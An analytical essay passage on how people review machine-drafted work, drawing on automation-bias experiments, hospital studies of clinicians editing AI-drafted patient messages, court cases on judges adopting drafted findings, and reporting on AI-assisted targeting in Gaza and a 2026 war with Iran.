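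The wrong advice still lowered accuracy. Parasuraman and colleagues show the accuracy on those trials only in a chart, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Participants scored about 94% in an earlier block, when the aid was always right. If they did equally well whenever the aid that was right 80% of the time gave correct advice, they scored about 68% when it was wrong, some 15 points below their score without an aid. They still did better overall with the aid because it was right four times as often as it was wrong.

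Researchers haven't settled whether a more reliable machine makes people less vigilant. Studies usually find that people accept more wrong advice from an aid that is right most of the time. But in the experiment reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted the more reliable aid more and accepted its sound advice more often, yet rejected wrong advice about equally often with both aids. According to the review of earlier research in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people also often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect a machine to be flawless. The same review estimates that an aid may become worse than none at roughly 70–75% reliability, which is around the level of one of the tools in the July 2025 trial.

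### Deference with good reason

Accepting a machine's plan is justified deference when people do so because they have good evidence that the machine does better than they would on this kind of problem. It isn't automation bias, even if the plan turns out to be bad. An inexperienced crew with an hour to solve unfamiliar problems would do far better with the best tool's plans than with its own. Participants in the 2012 experiment who deferred in the same way would have done slightly worse than with no aid. An observer would see people clicking "accept" in both cases, and would need both track records to tell which was bias.

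Those records have to come from similar conditions. A colonel who has spent twenty years learning to defend rivers is in a different position from an airman asked to protect a drifting ship, and software that reads messy reports in the field may not perform as well as a tool whose makers cleaned its data beforehand. The 97% is therefore a reason for a headquarters to test its own software against its own staff, on the problems it expects to face, but not yet a reason for the brigade at the river crossing to defer to its software.

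Reviewers also have to stop deferring to the software when they have information it lacks. If a patrol waded the ford this morning, the commander should overrule a plan that treats it as impassable, however good the software's record is. The software's average performance doesn't measure its reliability when its information is known to be wrong.

The same goes for checks that take seconds. An officer who checks whether each plan's chosen sensor can see through today's cloud will seldom raise a false alarm, because the question has a definite answer. If officers using a set of such questions still caught 80% of the bad plans but objected to only 1% of the good ones, about seven in ten objections would be right, and a commander would have reason to keep listening. Officers would need to base the questions on the software's known errors and add one whenever a plan failed in a way nobody had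 thought to check.

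## Doctors editing AI-drafted messages to patients

Hospitals, unlike the Air Force, have published figures on how often people use or change what a machine drafts for them. Patients in many health systems can message their doctors through a secure website, and since 2023 some hospitals have had a language model draft the replies. The doctor reads the draft, changes it or starts again, and sends the result under their own name. A bad reply usually does less damage than a bad military order, but in both cases a busy professional is responsible for text that a machine wrote.

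### The same job with and without a draft

In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists at a Boston hospital answered messages from invented patients, first from scratch and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The unaided replies averaged 34 words. The drafts averaged 169 words, and still averaged 160 after editing.

The researchers also sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, and found that the edited replies differed sharply from the unaided ones but not detectably from the drafts. The drafts offered more education and self-care advice than doctors did when writing alone, and were much less likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. Since the edited replies followed the drafts' overall pattern, the doctors probably didn't add much of what was missing.

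Doctors writing without AI drafts hardly agreed on what to include. Their agreement scored 0.10 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With drafts, it rose to 0.52. Chen and colleagues see a possible benefit, because patients would get more consistent advice. But two people who lightly edit the same draft will produce similar messages even if the draft is bad. If several brigades planned with the same software, similar orders would be equally poor evidence that the orders were right.

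The task favoured the drafts, because the researchers asked the doctors to edit each one until it was clinically acceptable. A doctor could do that while leaving in much that they would never have written. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a draft changes what doctors send, but weaker evidence of any change in what they think.

In an Indian study, one doctor sent advice he disagreed with. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, gave nine eye surgeons 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another could type changes into a GPT-4o draft, and a third could tell the model what to change. When surgeons could type into the drafts, they changed only 34 of the 144.

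One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The surgeon's own advice was two weeks, but he kept the draft's advice because it was "not completely wrong". This looks like the default effect, since he still knew what he would have advised. Counting the errors left after editing would miss this, because one week may be defensible advice.

The drafts improved the answers on average, so it was reasonable for surgeons to leave most of a good draft unchanged. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated those that began as AI drafts more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch.

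All the time saving came from answers the surgeons left unchanged. Answers they edited by hand took 50 seconds on average, about the same as the 52 seconds for writing from scratch. The study's averages imply that the unchanged answers took about 21 seconds each, enough to read some sixty words once and think briefly about them. Writing an operations order takes far longer than reading one, so a headquarters would save time even with careful review. But if it also expects the review to be quick, it may be counting on officers to leave most of the draft unchanged.

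### When doctors can ignore the draft

In ordinary hospital use, doctors can usually write their replies from scratch, and many do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so a usage rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts the drafts for unanswered messages. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafting, hospital pilots generally found low use and a near-universal need for edits.

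Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in the spring of 2024. The clinicians saw each patient's message beside a GPT-4 draft, and in 529 cases (58%) they chose to start from the draft rather than from scratch. Only 227 of the sent replies kept more than a tenth of the draft, the study's main cut-off. Those replies kept a median of 86% of the draft's words.

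The hospital could therefore truthfully report that clinicians started from the draft most of the time, that they made real use of it a quarter of the time, or that they kept nearly all of it. The quarter may be too low, because the other 302 replies, which supposedly kept less than a tenth, still scored 58% on the measure that produced the 86%. Those two figures are hard to reconcile. Counting single words also overstates how much of the draft clinicians kept. Replies they wrote from scratch scored 16%, presumably because any two replies about the same illness share some words.

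Doctors can use few drafts yet edit those only lightly, because they choose which drafts to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor receives 100 drafts and 20 of them roughly match what the doctor already meant to write. The doctor sends those 20 with a few words changed and writes the other 80 replies from scratch. The share of draft text kept is 95% for the drafts used and 19% for all the drafts offered. Neither figure is evidence that the drafts influenced the doctor's judgement, since the doctor kept only what they already agreed with.

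The same selection appears in a Berlin programme that monitors kidney transplant patients at home. Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation*, analysed 22,157 suggested messages up to March 2026. Three nurses did most of the reviewing, and they could send a suggestion, change it or let it lapse. The software filled in templates that clinicians had approved in advance, so the text was safer than a free-form draft.

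| Type of message | Suggestions | Share sent | Of those sent, share left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | 4,949 | 98% | 92% |
| Reminder to send missing measurements | 14,240 | 80% | 97% |
| Warning about an abnormal reading | 2,968 | 20% | 80% |

The nurses used only a fifth of the warnings about abnormal readings, but they sent most of that fifth unchanged. When they changed a warning, they often added information unavailable to the software, such as what a patient had said on the phone. A report that gave only the last column would make the software look nearly as good at warnings as at appointment reminders.

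A doctor who is free to ignore a draft may still be influenced by it. In the Dutch hospital, the draft was on the screen before the clinician chose a blank page, so the clinician could have taken an idea from it and put it in their own words. In Berlin, staff sent fewer than 200 messages a month before the software arrived and more than 1,000 afterwards. Roller and colleagues say they can't show that the software caused the rise. If it did, it changed which patients heard from the hospital, even though a nurse approved every message.

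A better test of influence would compare the edited reply with one from a clinician who never saw the draft. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) suggests how little the two might overlap by chance. It compared replies that expert clinicians wrote independently with drafts from three small language models. With minimal instructions, the models' drafts contained on average 26% of what the experts wrote, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the experts' replies. The Dutch figures count words rather than content and come from a stronger model, so they can't be compared directly with these. But a draft that keeps 86% of its words has probably influenced what the doctor said as well as saving typing, unless the doctor chose it because it was unusually close to what they would have written anyway.

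### Errors that doctors leave in

Clinicians also filter out some errors by choosing which drafts to use. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford ran an automated checker over 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132 (*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, 2025). It found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. Clinicians were particularly good at avoiding drafts that didn't fully answer the question, greeted the patient by the wrong name or contained another patient's data.

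The researchers also report that some subtle errors were more common in the drafts clinicians used, including failures to send a patient for more urgent care. The evidence is thin. The largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of 132 drafts. In a test against a physician's labels, more than half of the specific errors the checker flagged were ones the physician hadn't marked. And they ran the checker on the drafts rather than the sent replies, so the results don't show which errors the clinicians went on to fix.

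A trial in a children's emergency department did track errors into the final document. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, Yesil (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge papers prepared either in the usual way or from an AI draft. They analysed 58 of the AI drafts and found that doctors had edited 48 (83%).

The doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the AI had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. So 18% of the unsupported statements and 73% of the wrong expansions survived, or 45% of the errors overall. None of the discrepancies in the final medical records was serious. The rates are rough because there were only 22 errors of each kind, but the gap between them is large, and the share of drafts edited would not have revealed it.

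A doctor who has just examined a child is likely to notice an invented symptom, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice, perhaps because the doctor already knows what the letters stand for and reads the right meaning into the wrong phrase. Wrong unit names in a military order could be missed in the same way, although the section chiefs at Fort Polk caught some.

In that trial the AI made the mistakes itself, so the researchers could count only the ones they found. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. They then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

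The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. These drops combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm alone. The radiologists were also reviewing a category on a scale, which is much less to check than a page of text. Even so, experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it, although the radiologists could see the images the whole time.

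Doctors will probably edit drafts differently as models improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote them. Replies from customised versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39 out of 5 for quality, against 2.95 for the drafting tool built into the hospital's records software. The clinicians also expected them to need much less editing. They didn't edit any replies, however, so the study didn't test whether they would have caught the remaining errors. Both models date from 2025, and current ones would probably need even less editing. As with the Air Force's planning tools, fewer mistakes would also give reviewers less reason to keep checking.

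### From an inbox to an order

Doctors and commanders both review fluent text under time pressure, and both often need facts from outside the text to spot its errors. One of the Indian drafts told patients to fast for six hours before surgery. The sentence reads well and would suit an operation under general anaesthetic, but a surgeon recognised it as wrong because cataract operations normally use a local one. In Berlin, the software worked from a copy of the records made at four each morning, so a suggestion could be out of date before a nurse opened it. A draft order that calls the ford impassable could likewise be wrong because it applies a rule that doesn't fit the place, or because it relies on a report that a patrol has since superseded.

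An AI draft can also offer an answer where a question is needed. Seegmiller and colleagues found that language models had particular trouble writing the questions a clinician would use to learn more from a patient. A useful sentence in the river-crossing plan might likewise be a question, such as whether anyone has measured the ford this week.

Reviewing patient messages differs from approving orders in other ways. A doctor usually reviews a message alone, while a commander has a staff, who should catch more errors if they don't each assume that someone else has checked. A patient can write back about a confusing answer, but a commander gets no such warning from an enemy who finds an unguarded ford. An order also matters more than a single message, so a commander may well read more carefully than these doctors did. However, a doctor who sees thousands of short drafts learns their usual faults,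 while a commander may sign only a few orders in an exercise.

The largest difference between doctors and commanders is how much work it takes to ignore the draft. A doctor who dislikes one can write 34 words instead, while a commander who wants an order written from scratch has to ask the staff for hours of work they may not have time to do. That makes the commander's position more like that of the Boston and Indian doctors, whose task began with a draft, than that of the New York staff, who didn't use most of theirs. Low use in hospitals is therefore little reason to expect commanders to set a finished order aside.

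Commanders are also more likely to change an order by telling the model what to change than by typing the change themselves. The Indian surgeons changed more answers that way, 51 of 144, but the model sometimes made the wrong change. When told to remove the third sentence of one answer, it deleted the second. The screen marked every addition and deletion, which helped the surgeons catch these mistakes. A commander who asks the model to move one company would need the same marking across the whole order, including the annexes, to see what else the model changed.

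## Judges signing orders that others drafted

Judges sometimes have to prove that a decision was their own, which doctors who send a machine's draft rarely have to do. Lawyers have long drafted findings and orders for judges to sign, and when the losing side complains, a higher court must rule on whether the judge who signed made the decision. The drafters in the older cases argued for one side, so those cases aren't evidence about AI. But in several of them somebody counted how much of the draft survived, and a court then had to decide what to conclude from the count.

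### A judgment copied from one side

In 2012 Judge Simon Brown heard a case in Birmingham, England, in which the trading firm IG Markets sought more than €2 million in trading losses from a father and son, the Crinions. Each man argued that he did not owe the money. After both sides sent in written closing arguments, Brown took the Word file of the arguments by IG Markets' barrister, changed it a little and issued it as his judgment.

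The Crinions appealed and, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013), showed that 94% of the judgment's content came from the barrister's submissions. The file's properties listed the barrister as its author. Lord Justice Underhill called the method "thoroughly bad practice", but the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in May 2013. It thought the judgment contained just enough of Brown's own material to suggest that he had engaged with the Crinions' arguments.

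The legal blog post *Do easy cases make bad law?* (Further or Alternatively, 2013) argues that this is unsatisfactory. If the judgment was defective, it should not have stood, and if the other 6% was enough to save it, every judge could save time by doing the same. The objection is fair, but 6% isn't absurdly little, because one sentence giving a reason for rejecting a defence is better evidence of thought than ten pages of paraphrase.

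The case was also easy, as the blog post points out. Underhill had seen nothing to suggest that the Crinions ever had a real defence, so a judge who wrote the whole judgment himself would probably have ruled the same way. The 94% indicates who wrote the judgment, but it is poor evidence that the barrister's draft changed the result.

### The "own mind" test

The Supreme Court of Canada set out a test for such cases in the same month. A baby had suffered brain damage during birth at a Vancouver hospital, and the trial judge found three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable for about $4 million. He had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs (87%) from the family's submissions without saying so. The other 47 were mainly in his own words.

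British Columbia's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial by two votes to one because it wasn't satisfied that the trial judge had reached his own conclusions. All nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). They presumed that a judge decides independently and impartially, and held that copying alone does not rebut this presumption. It is rebutted only if the copying would lead a reasonable, well-informed observer to think that the judge never "put her mind to the evidence and the issues" or made an independent decision.

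The judge passed the test because he had rejected some of the family's arguments, discussed several of the issues himself, written his own final conclusions and awarded a different sum than the family requested.

The Supreme Court then considered whether the judge had been right, and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. The fifth, an obstetrician, remained liable only for failing to explain the risk of a ruptured uterus properly. In the court's view, the judge had made the decision himself but had got most of it wrong. Copying may not have caused the errors, since judges who write every word themselves also misread medical evidence. But a commander could likewise show that a decision was their own, by moving the reserve in a draft order and rejecting a recommendation or two, and still approve an order that leaves the ford unguarded.

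The court did not recommend copying. In a passage reproduced in BC Injury Law's *"The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying" Discussed by the Supreme Court*, it explained that writing reasons in their own words helps judges work through the issues, especially in complex cases with disputed facts. Thirty years earlier, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit had made a similar point in *Jones v. International Paper Company*, warning that a judge is more likely to overlook important evidence when the findings don't come from the judge's own analysis.

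These are judges' impressions of their own profession, but they fit the Ohio State experiment, in which pilots who drew their own routes were more likely to notice how close the storm was.

### The American rule

US law gives the person who signs even more benefit of the doubt. The leading case, *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), began when a North Carolina town hired a man as its recreation director and turned down the only woman who had applied. She sued for discrimination. The text of the judgment on FindLaw describes how the trial judge went about the decision:

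1. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum saying that she had won and why.
2. The judge asked her lawyers to expand the memorandum into detailed findings.
3. The town objected to their draft at length, and her lawyers replied.
4. The judge issued findings that differed considerably from the draft in organisation and content.

A federal appeals court thought this method justified closer scrutiny of the findings. The Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that they were the judge's "own considered conclusions". It also restated a broader rule, quoted in LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), that even when a judge adopts one side's proposed findings word for word, they are the court's findings, and a higher court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous. The higher court must have a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. If the evidence supports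 two plausible readings, the trial judge's reading stands.

Courts applying the Canadian test at least consider whether the judge did the thinking. Under the American rule, signing the findings makes them the judge's own, and the court then considers whether they are plainly wrong.

The trial judge did much more than the rule required, writing a memorandum that gave an independent first judgement, with reasons, before any draft existed. The appeals court objected to this step, and its objection had some merit. The Supreme Court itself acknowledged that lawyers who already know they have won may overreach and exaggerate when they write up the findings.

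A language model could introduce the same problem. If a commander chooses a plan and tells the software to write it up, the software will probably make the best case for the plan and play down its weaknesses. The town's objections gave some protection against this at step 3. A brigade that dictates its plan to an AI tool, as the one at Fort Polk did, could copy that step by having an officer write objections to the draft before the commander signs it.

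### Death-penalty findings in Houston

Texas death row prisoners can ask the trial court to consider matters their trial never dealt with, such as evidence their lawyer failed to find. Both sides file proposed findings. The judge then enters written findings and recommends whether to grant relief, and the state's highest criminal court makes the final decision.

In *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (2018), Steiker, Marcus and Posel compared prosecutors' drafts with what judges signed in Harris County, which includes Houston. They had complete records for 191 contested sets of findings since 1995.

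| | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors' findings that judges adopted word for word | 20,261 of 21,275 | 95% |
| Sets that judges adopted whole | 183 of 191 | 96% |
| Sets that judges signed under the prosecutors' own heading | 167 of 191 | 87% |
| Sets with a confirmed live hearing | 25 of 191 | 13% |
| Recommendations against the prisoner that contained original work by the judge | 2 of 185 | 1% |

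A typical judge struck out nothing, and nearly all of the 1,014 findings that judges did not adopt came from the eight remaining sets. In six of those eight, the judge recommended relief for the prisoner. An average survival rate, such as the 95% here, can hide this pattern, in which reviewers either sign everything or reach a different result.

A set contained about 111 findings on average. A judge who examined each finding separately and agreed with the exact wording 99% of the time would adopt a set of that length whole only about a third of the time. To adopt 96% of sets whole, the judge would have to disagree with only about one finding in 2,700. Real disagreements tend to cluster, so this calculation overstates the agreement required. The prosecutors may also have usually been right, since most of these prisoners may have had weak claims and many findings in any set are uncontroversial.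 Even so, it's hard to see how careful review of disputed facts could produce so few changes.

The files contain more direct evidence. One judge signed 105 findings the day after prosecutors filed them, and another signed 61 on the day of filing. A third signed a set with the handwritten note, "I think I've previously signed this." In one case the judge signed the prosecutors' findings before the prisoner's lawyers had filed theirs, apparently by mistake. About a month later, after the lawyers had filed, the judge signed the same findings again.

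A judge who signed a draft soon after it was filed may still have read it. Sticky notes in the files suggest that prosecutors sometimes gave judges copies privately, so a judge may have had longer than the dates indicate. That would be a different failing, because the prisoner's lawyers could not answer a document they hadn't seen. Steiker and colleagues teach in a law school's death-penalty clinic and strongly oppose the practice, but anyone could repeat their counts, which come from comparing documents in court files.

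Texas law gave these judges a rival draft written by people who wanted the opposite result, but it made almost no difference. The brigade commander usually has no rival draft, and asking a second AI model for a competing plan would help just as little if the commander never read it closely.

### Is the test too easy to pass?

The main criticism of these rules is that a judge can hardly fail to meet them. Steiker and colleagues point out that federal courts defer even to rubber-stamped findings, so later judges treat the prosecutors' account as the considered view of a neutral judge. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) describes an Alabama case in which the state attorney general's office wrote an 89-page order. The court adopted it word for word one business day after receiving it, with "proposed" still in the title. The state tried to execute the prisoner, Doyle Hamm, in February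 2018.

The test concerns what a judge was thinking, but nearly all the evidence is on paper. A judge who read everything and found one side's text accurate may sign the same document as a judge who read nothing. The Canadian presumption resolves that doubt in the judge's favour. The test also doesn't give firm guidance for cases between the extremes. Two of three appeal judges in British Columbia thought the hospital judgment failed, while nine judges on the Supreme Court of Canada considered the same 321 copied paragraphs and thought it passed.

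Under a stricter rule based on the amount of copying, losing parties could demand a new trial because of the wording of a sound judgment, and judges would paraphrase to protect themselves. Sir Stephen Sedley, who sat on the Crinions' appeal, remarked that computers had made such copying "seductively easy" and also "embarrassingly easy to demonstrate". Language models have made it harder to demonstrate. They can reword a whole draft in seconds, which would remove nearly all of its original wording and leave every conclusion in place.

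A decision-maker can still fail, as the Singapore Court of Appeal's *DJP v DJO* (2025) shows. A panel of three arbitrators, who act as private judges in commercial disputes, had issued a 451-paragraph award. At least 212 of those paragraphs (47%) came from awards in two earlier disputes with different claimants. The presiding arbitrator had also presided over those disputes, but the other two had not taken part. The court upheld a ruling that set the award aside.

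The share copied in Singapore was about half that in the English case, so the amount of copying can't explain the different outcomes. The source of the text mattered more. The Crinions had at least been able to read and answer IG Markets' arguments. According to Arbitration Law Monthly's *Rules of natural justice*, the copying in Singapore gave an appearance of bias, kept the parties from addressing material that the arbitrators relied on, and put the other two arbitrators on an unequal footing. RF Arbitration's *Singapore Court of Appeal* reports that the copying also brought in the wrong contract terms.

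An AI draft can resemble the Singapore award more than the English judgment, because a language model may also fill a document with material from outside the case. If a brigade's software adapts the order from its last exercise, the new order may read well but contain boundaries or timings from that exercise. The staff would not have argued about them, because no one would know they came from elsewhere.

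### Two US orders withdrawn in 2025

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with the help of AI. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October to ask what had happened. The judges replied through the federal courts' administrative office.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June in a lawsuit by investors against the company CorMedix. On 22 July the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about a series of errors. Grassley (2025) lists them in his letter: the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted passages that weren't in the decisions it cited, and gave the wrong outcomes for earlier cases. Neals (2025) explained that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone,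 although both the judge's and the law school's policies forbade it.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order on 20 July that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that, according to the state's attorney general, the order named the wrong plaintiffs and defendants, contained false allegations and misquoted the law. Wingate replaced the order three days later but declined in August to explain the mistakes. In his October letter, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information about the case.

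Both judges said their staff normally put every draft through several levels of review, including a citation check, before it goes on the public record. They said that in each case an early draft went on the record without that review.

If this is right, the review that might have caught the errors in the two orders didn't take place, so neither order is an example of a judge reading a machine's draft and missing them. The letters show that an official order is weak evidence that anybody reviewed it, but they can't show how well a judge resists being swayed by a fluent draft. Neither letter makes clear how much of the draft, if any, the judge read before it went out.

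| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Intern used ChatGPT for research | Clerk used Perplexity for drafting |
| Step that staff skipped | Multi-level review and citation check | Multi-level review and citation check |
| Changes afterwards | Put the spoken ban on AI research and drafting in writing; tightened the review | A second clerk reviews every draft before the judge sees it; staff print the cited cases and attach them to the final draft |

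Wingate's printouts should make invented quotations from cases easy to catch, but the second clerk would also have to check the draft against the case file to catch a wrong plaintiff or a false allegation. Neals's written ban is clearer than a spoken one, but the intern had already broken two policies, and a third may not stop the next intern. His tighter review is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting they used AI.

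Both sets of changes are meant to catch errors in a draft before it goes out. Neither judge mentioned writing down his own conclusions before reading a clerk's draft, a step that would offer some protection against a draft that is accurate but slanted. An extra reviewer helps only if drafts can't skip the review, as they did both times.

### Who reads the order afterwards

The courts found out about these errors from litigants, and the judges then withdrew the opinions, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. CorMedix's lawyers knew what their clients had said, had strong reason to check the quotations and could write to the judge, but the faulty opinion still stood for about three weeks.

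A military order has no such reader. The enemy has the strongest interest in finding its mistakes but doesn't see the order and wouldn't point them out. Nobody can appeal the order before it takes effect, and a court can undo more of the harm from a bad ruling than an army can from a bad attack. The Crinions and the Texas researchers could also count the copying because they had the lawyers' versions to compare, but headquarters don't publish their drafts.

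An opposing reader isn't enough unless somebody acts on the objections. Lawyers for the prisoners in Harris County contested the findings prosecutors had drafted, but the judges signed them anyway. An officer assigned to challenge a brigade's draft would need the commander to answer the challenges, or the role would soon become a formality.

The battalions that must carry out a military order are the closest thing it has to an opposing party. Their officers will read it closely, and they are likely to object to a rendezvous they can't reach in time or a fuel figure that is obviously too low. But each battalion mainly checks its own tasks, so if the order assigns nobody to guard a ford, no battalion has much reason to ask about it.

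## Machine-made targets and reports in Gaza and the Iran war

In wartime, outsiders usually learn about a bad military decision from the damage it did, and later from officers who talk to journalists. This evidence concerns decisions made against real enemies, which experiments on cadets or pilots cannot reproduce. But nobody fought the same war with human-made targets for comparison, and armies rarely publish logs of what each officer saw before approving a strike.

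Without those logs, it is hard to tell why a human approved a machine's mistake. The data may have been wrong, in which case a careful officer would have approved it too. Commanders may have set a policy that tolerated a certain number of errors. The officer may have had too little time, or may have trusted the machine too much. These causes need different remedies. Training officers to be sceptical does not correct an old satellite image, and a better image does not help officers who have been told to approve the list.

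### Twenty seconds a name

The best-known account is *'Lavender'*, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. *'Lavender'* is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a program of the same name that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, the program had marked as many as 37,000 people.

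One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving it, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The officer described having "zero added value as a human" in *'The machine did it coldly'*, by Bethan McKernan and Harry Davies, which the Guardian published the same day.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It told the Guardian that it didn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The denial contradicts the officers' testimony about what the software did. The two accounts of the review could both be accurate if officers often ignored the rules, since the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. But the officers say their superiors had approved the shortcut.

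The officers' own account suggests that commanders gave 20-second approvals because they knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong and had decided to accept it, rather than because of automation bias. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said that mistakes were "treated statistically".

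The officers' check supports this explanation. Confirming that a target was male would show when the program had marked a woman. It wouldn't show when a man merely shared a militant's name or was using a phone that a militant once owned, and the officers said Lavender made both mistakes. Even an officer who deeply distrusted the program would have approved those men by following the procedure. In the experiments by Shereshevsky and colleagues, Israeli personnel were warier of an AI's targets than of a human analyst's. Wary personnel could still approve a list because their superiors had told them to.

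Policy was also partly responsible for the officers' shortage of time. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Fifty officers working ten-hour days could have given every name ten minutes in less than two weeks. Ten minutes might not be enough to examine the intelligence properly, and the army may not have had fifty suitable officers to spare. But the officers described constant pressure to produce more targets, and a commander who wanted slower review could have asked for fewer.

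Senior commanders had started with a test, but they may still have trusted the program too much if they kept relying on the 90% figure. That figure came from one sample, and the officers said the army sometimes widened its definition of a militant, after which the program began marking police and civil-defence workers. An accuracy rate measured under a narrow definition may not hold under a broader one. Commanders also set limits that no officer at a screen could change. According to Abraham's sources, in the first weeks the army allowed strikes that would kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The military said it weighed expected civilian harm separately for each target.

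### A thousand targets and one school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir. Defense One (2026) describes Maven as a set of programs that generate targets, match weapons to them and assess the damage afterwards. To generate targets, Maven compares public information with secret sources, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Newsweek reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

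A thousand targets in a day averages one about every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken much longer. With 42 officers on duty at all times, an officer could have spent an hour reviewing each target that day. Planners also normally prepare many targets before a war starts, so some may have had weeks of review. The pace still matters because, with so many targets, even a very low error rate produces several bad strikes. An error rate of 0.5% across 1,000 targets would mean five.

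On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article strongly critical of the Trump administration, says that two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds. It gives death tolls ranging from 150 to 175 and says that at least 123 of the dead were children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the number of children killed at about 120. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

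According to Erfan, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. The Los Angeles Times, according to The Decoder, emphasised two other failures: others missed an intelligence analyst's note saying that the site was a school, and the military's computer systems didn't exchange information.

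These accounts are compatible, but they don't establish what the person who approved the strike did wrong. In Newsweek's version, warnings were ignored. An officer who read the analyst's note and went ahead anyway made a far worse mistake than one who never saw it. If the note was in a system the approving officer couldn't see, the officer had no contrary evidence to weigh against Maven's recommendation, and more scepticism might have made no difference.

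"Over-reliance on AI" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that officers accepted Maven's recommendation without the checks they were supposed to make, or that the Pentagon had cut the people who used to make those checks and left the work to software. Erfan describes a depleted civilian-protection office and an AI system doing work that had taken human analysts hours, which suggests the second meaning. In that case, the people who relied too much on AI were those who decided to cut staff, perhaps months before the strike, and the officers on duty had fewer people to check Maven's recommendations.

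Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). That could be true even if Maven recommended the school. A program that correctly combines out-of-date records will produce an out-of-date target, and a human analyst using the same records might well have picked it too. But if Maven displayed the target without showing how old the imagery was, its design would have made the mistake harder to notice, even if every part worked as intended.

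The system reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both statements are consistent with Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site, because a person can make the final decision on a target that software proposed.

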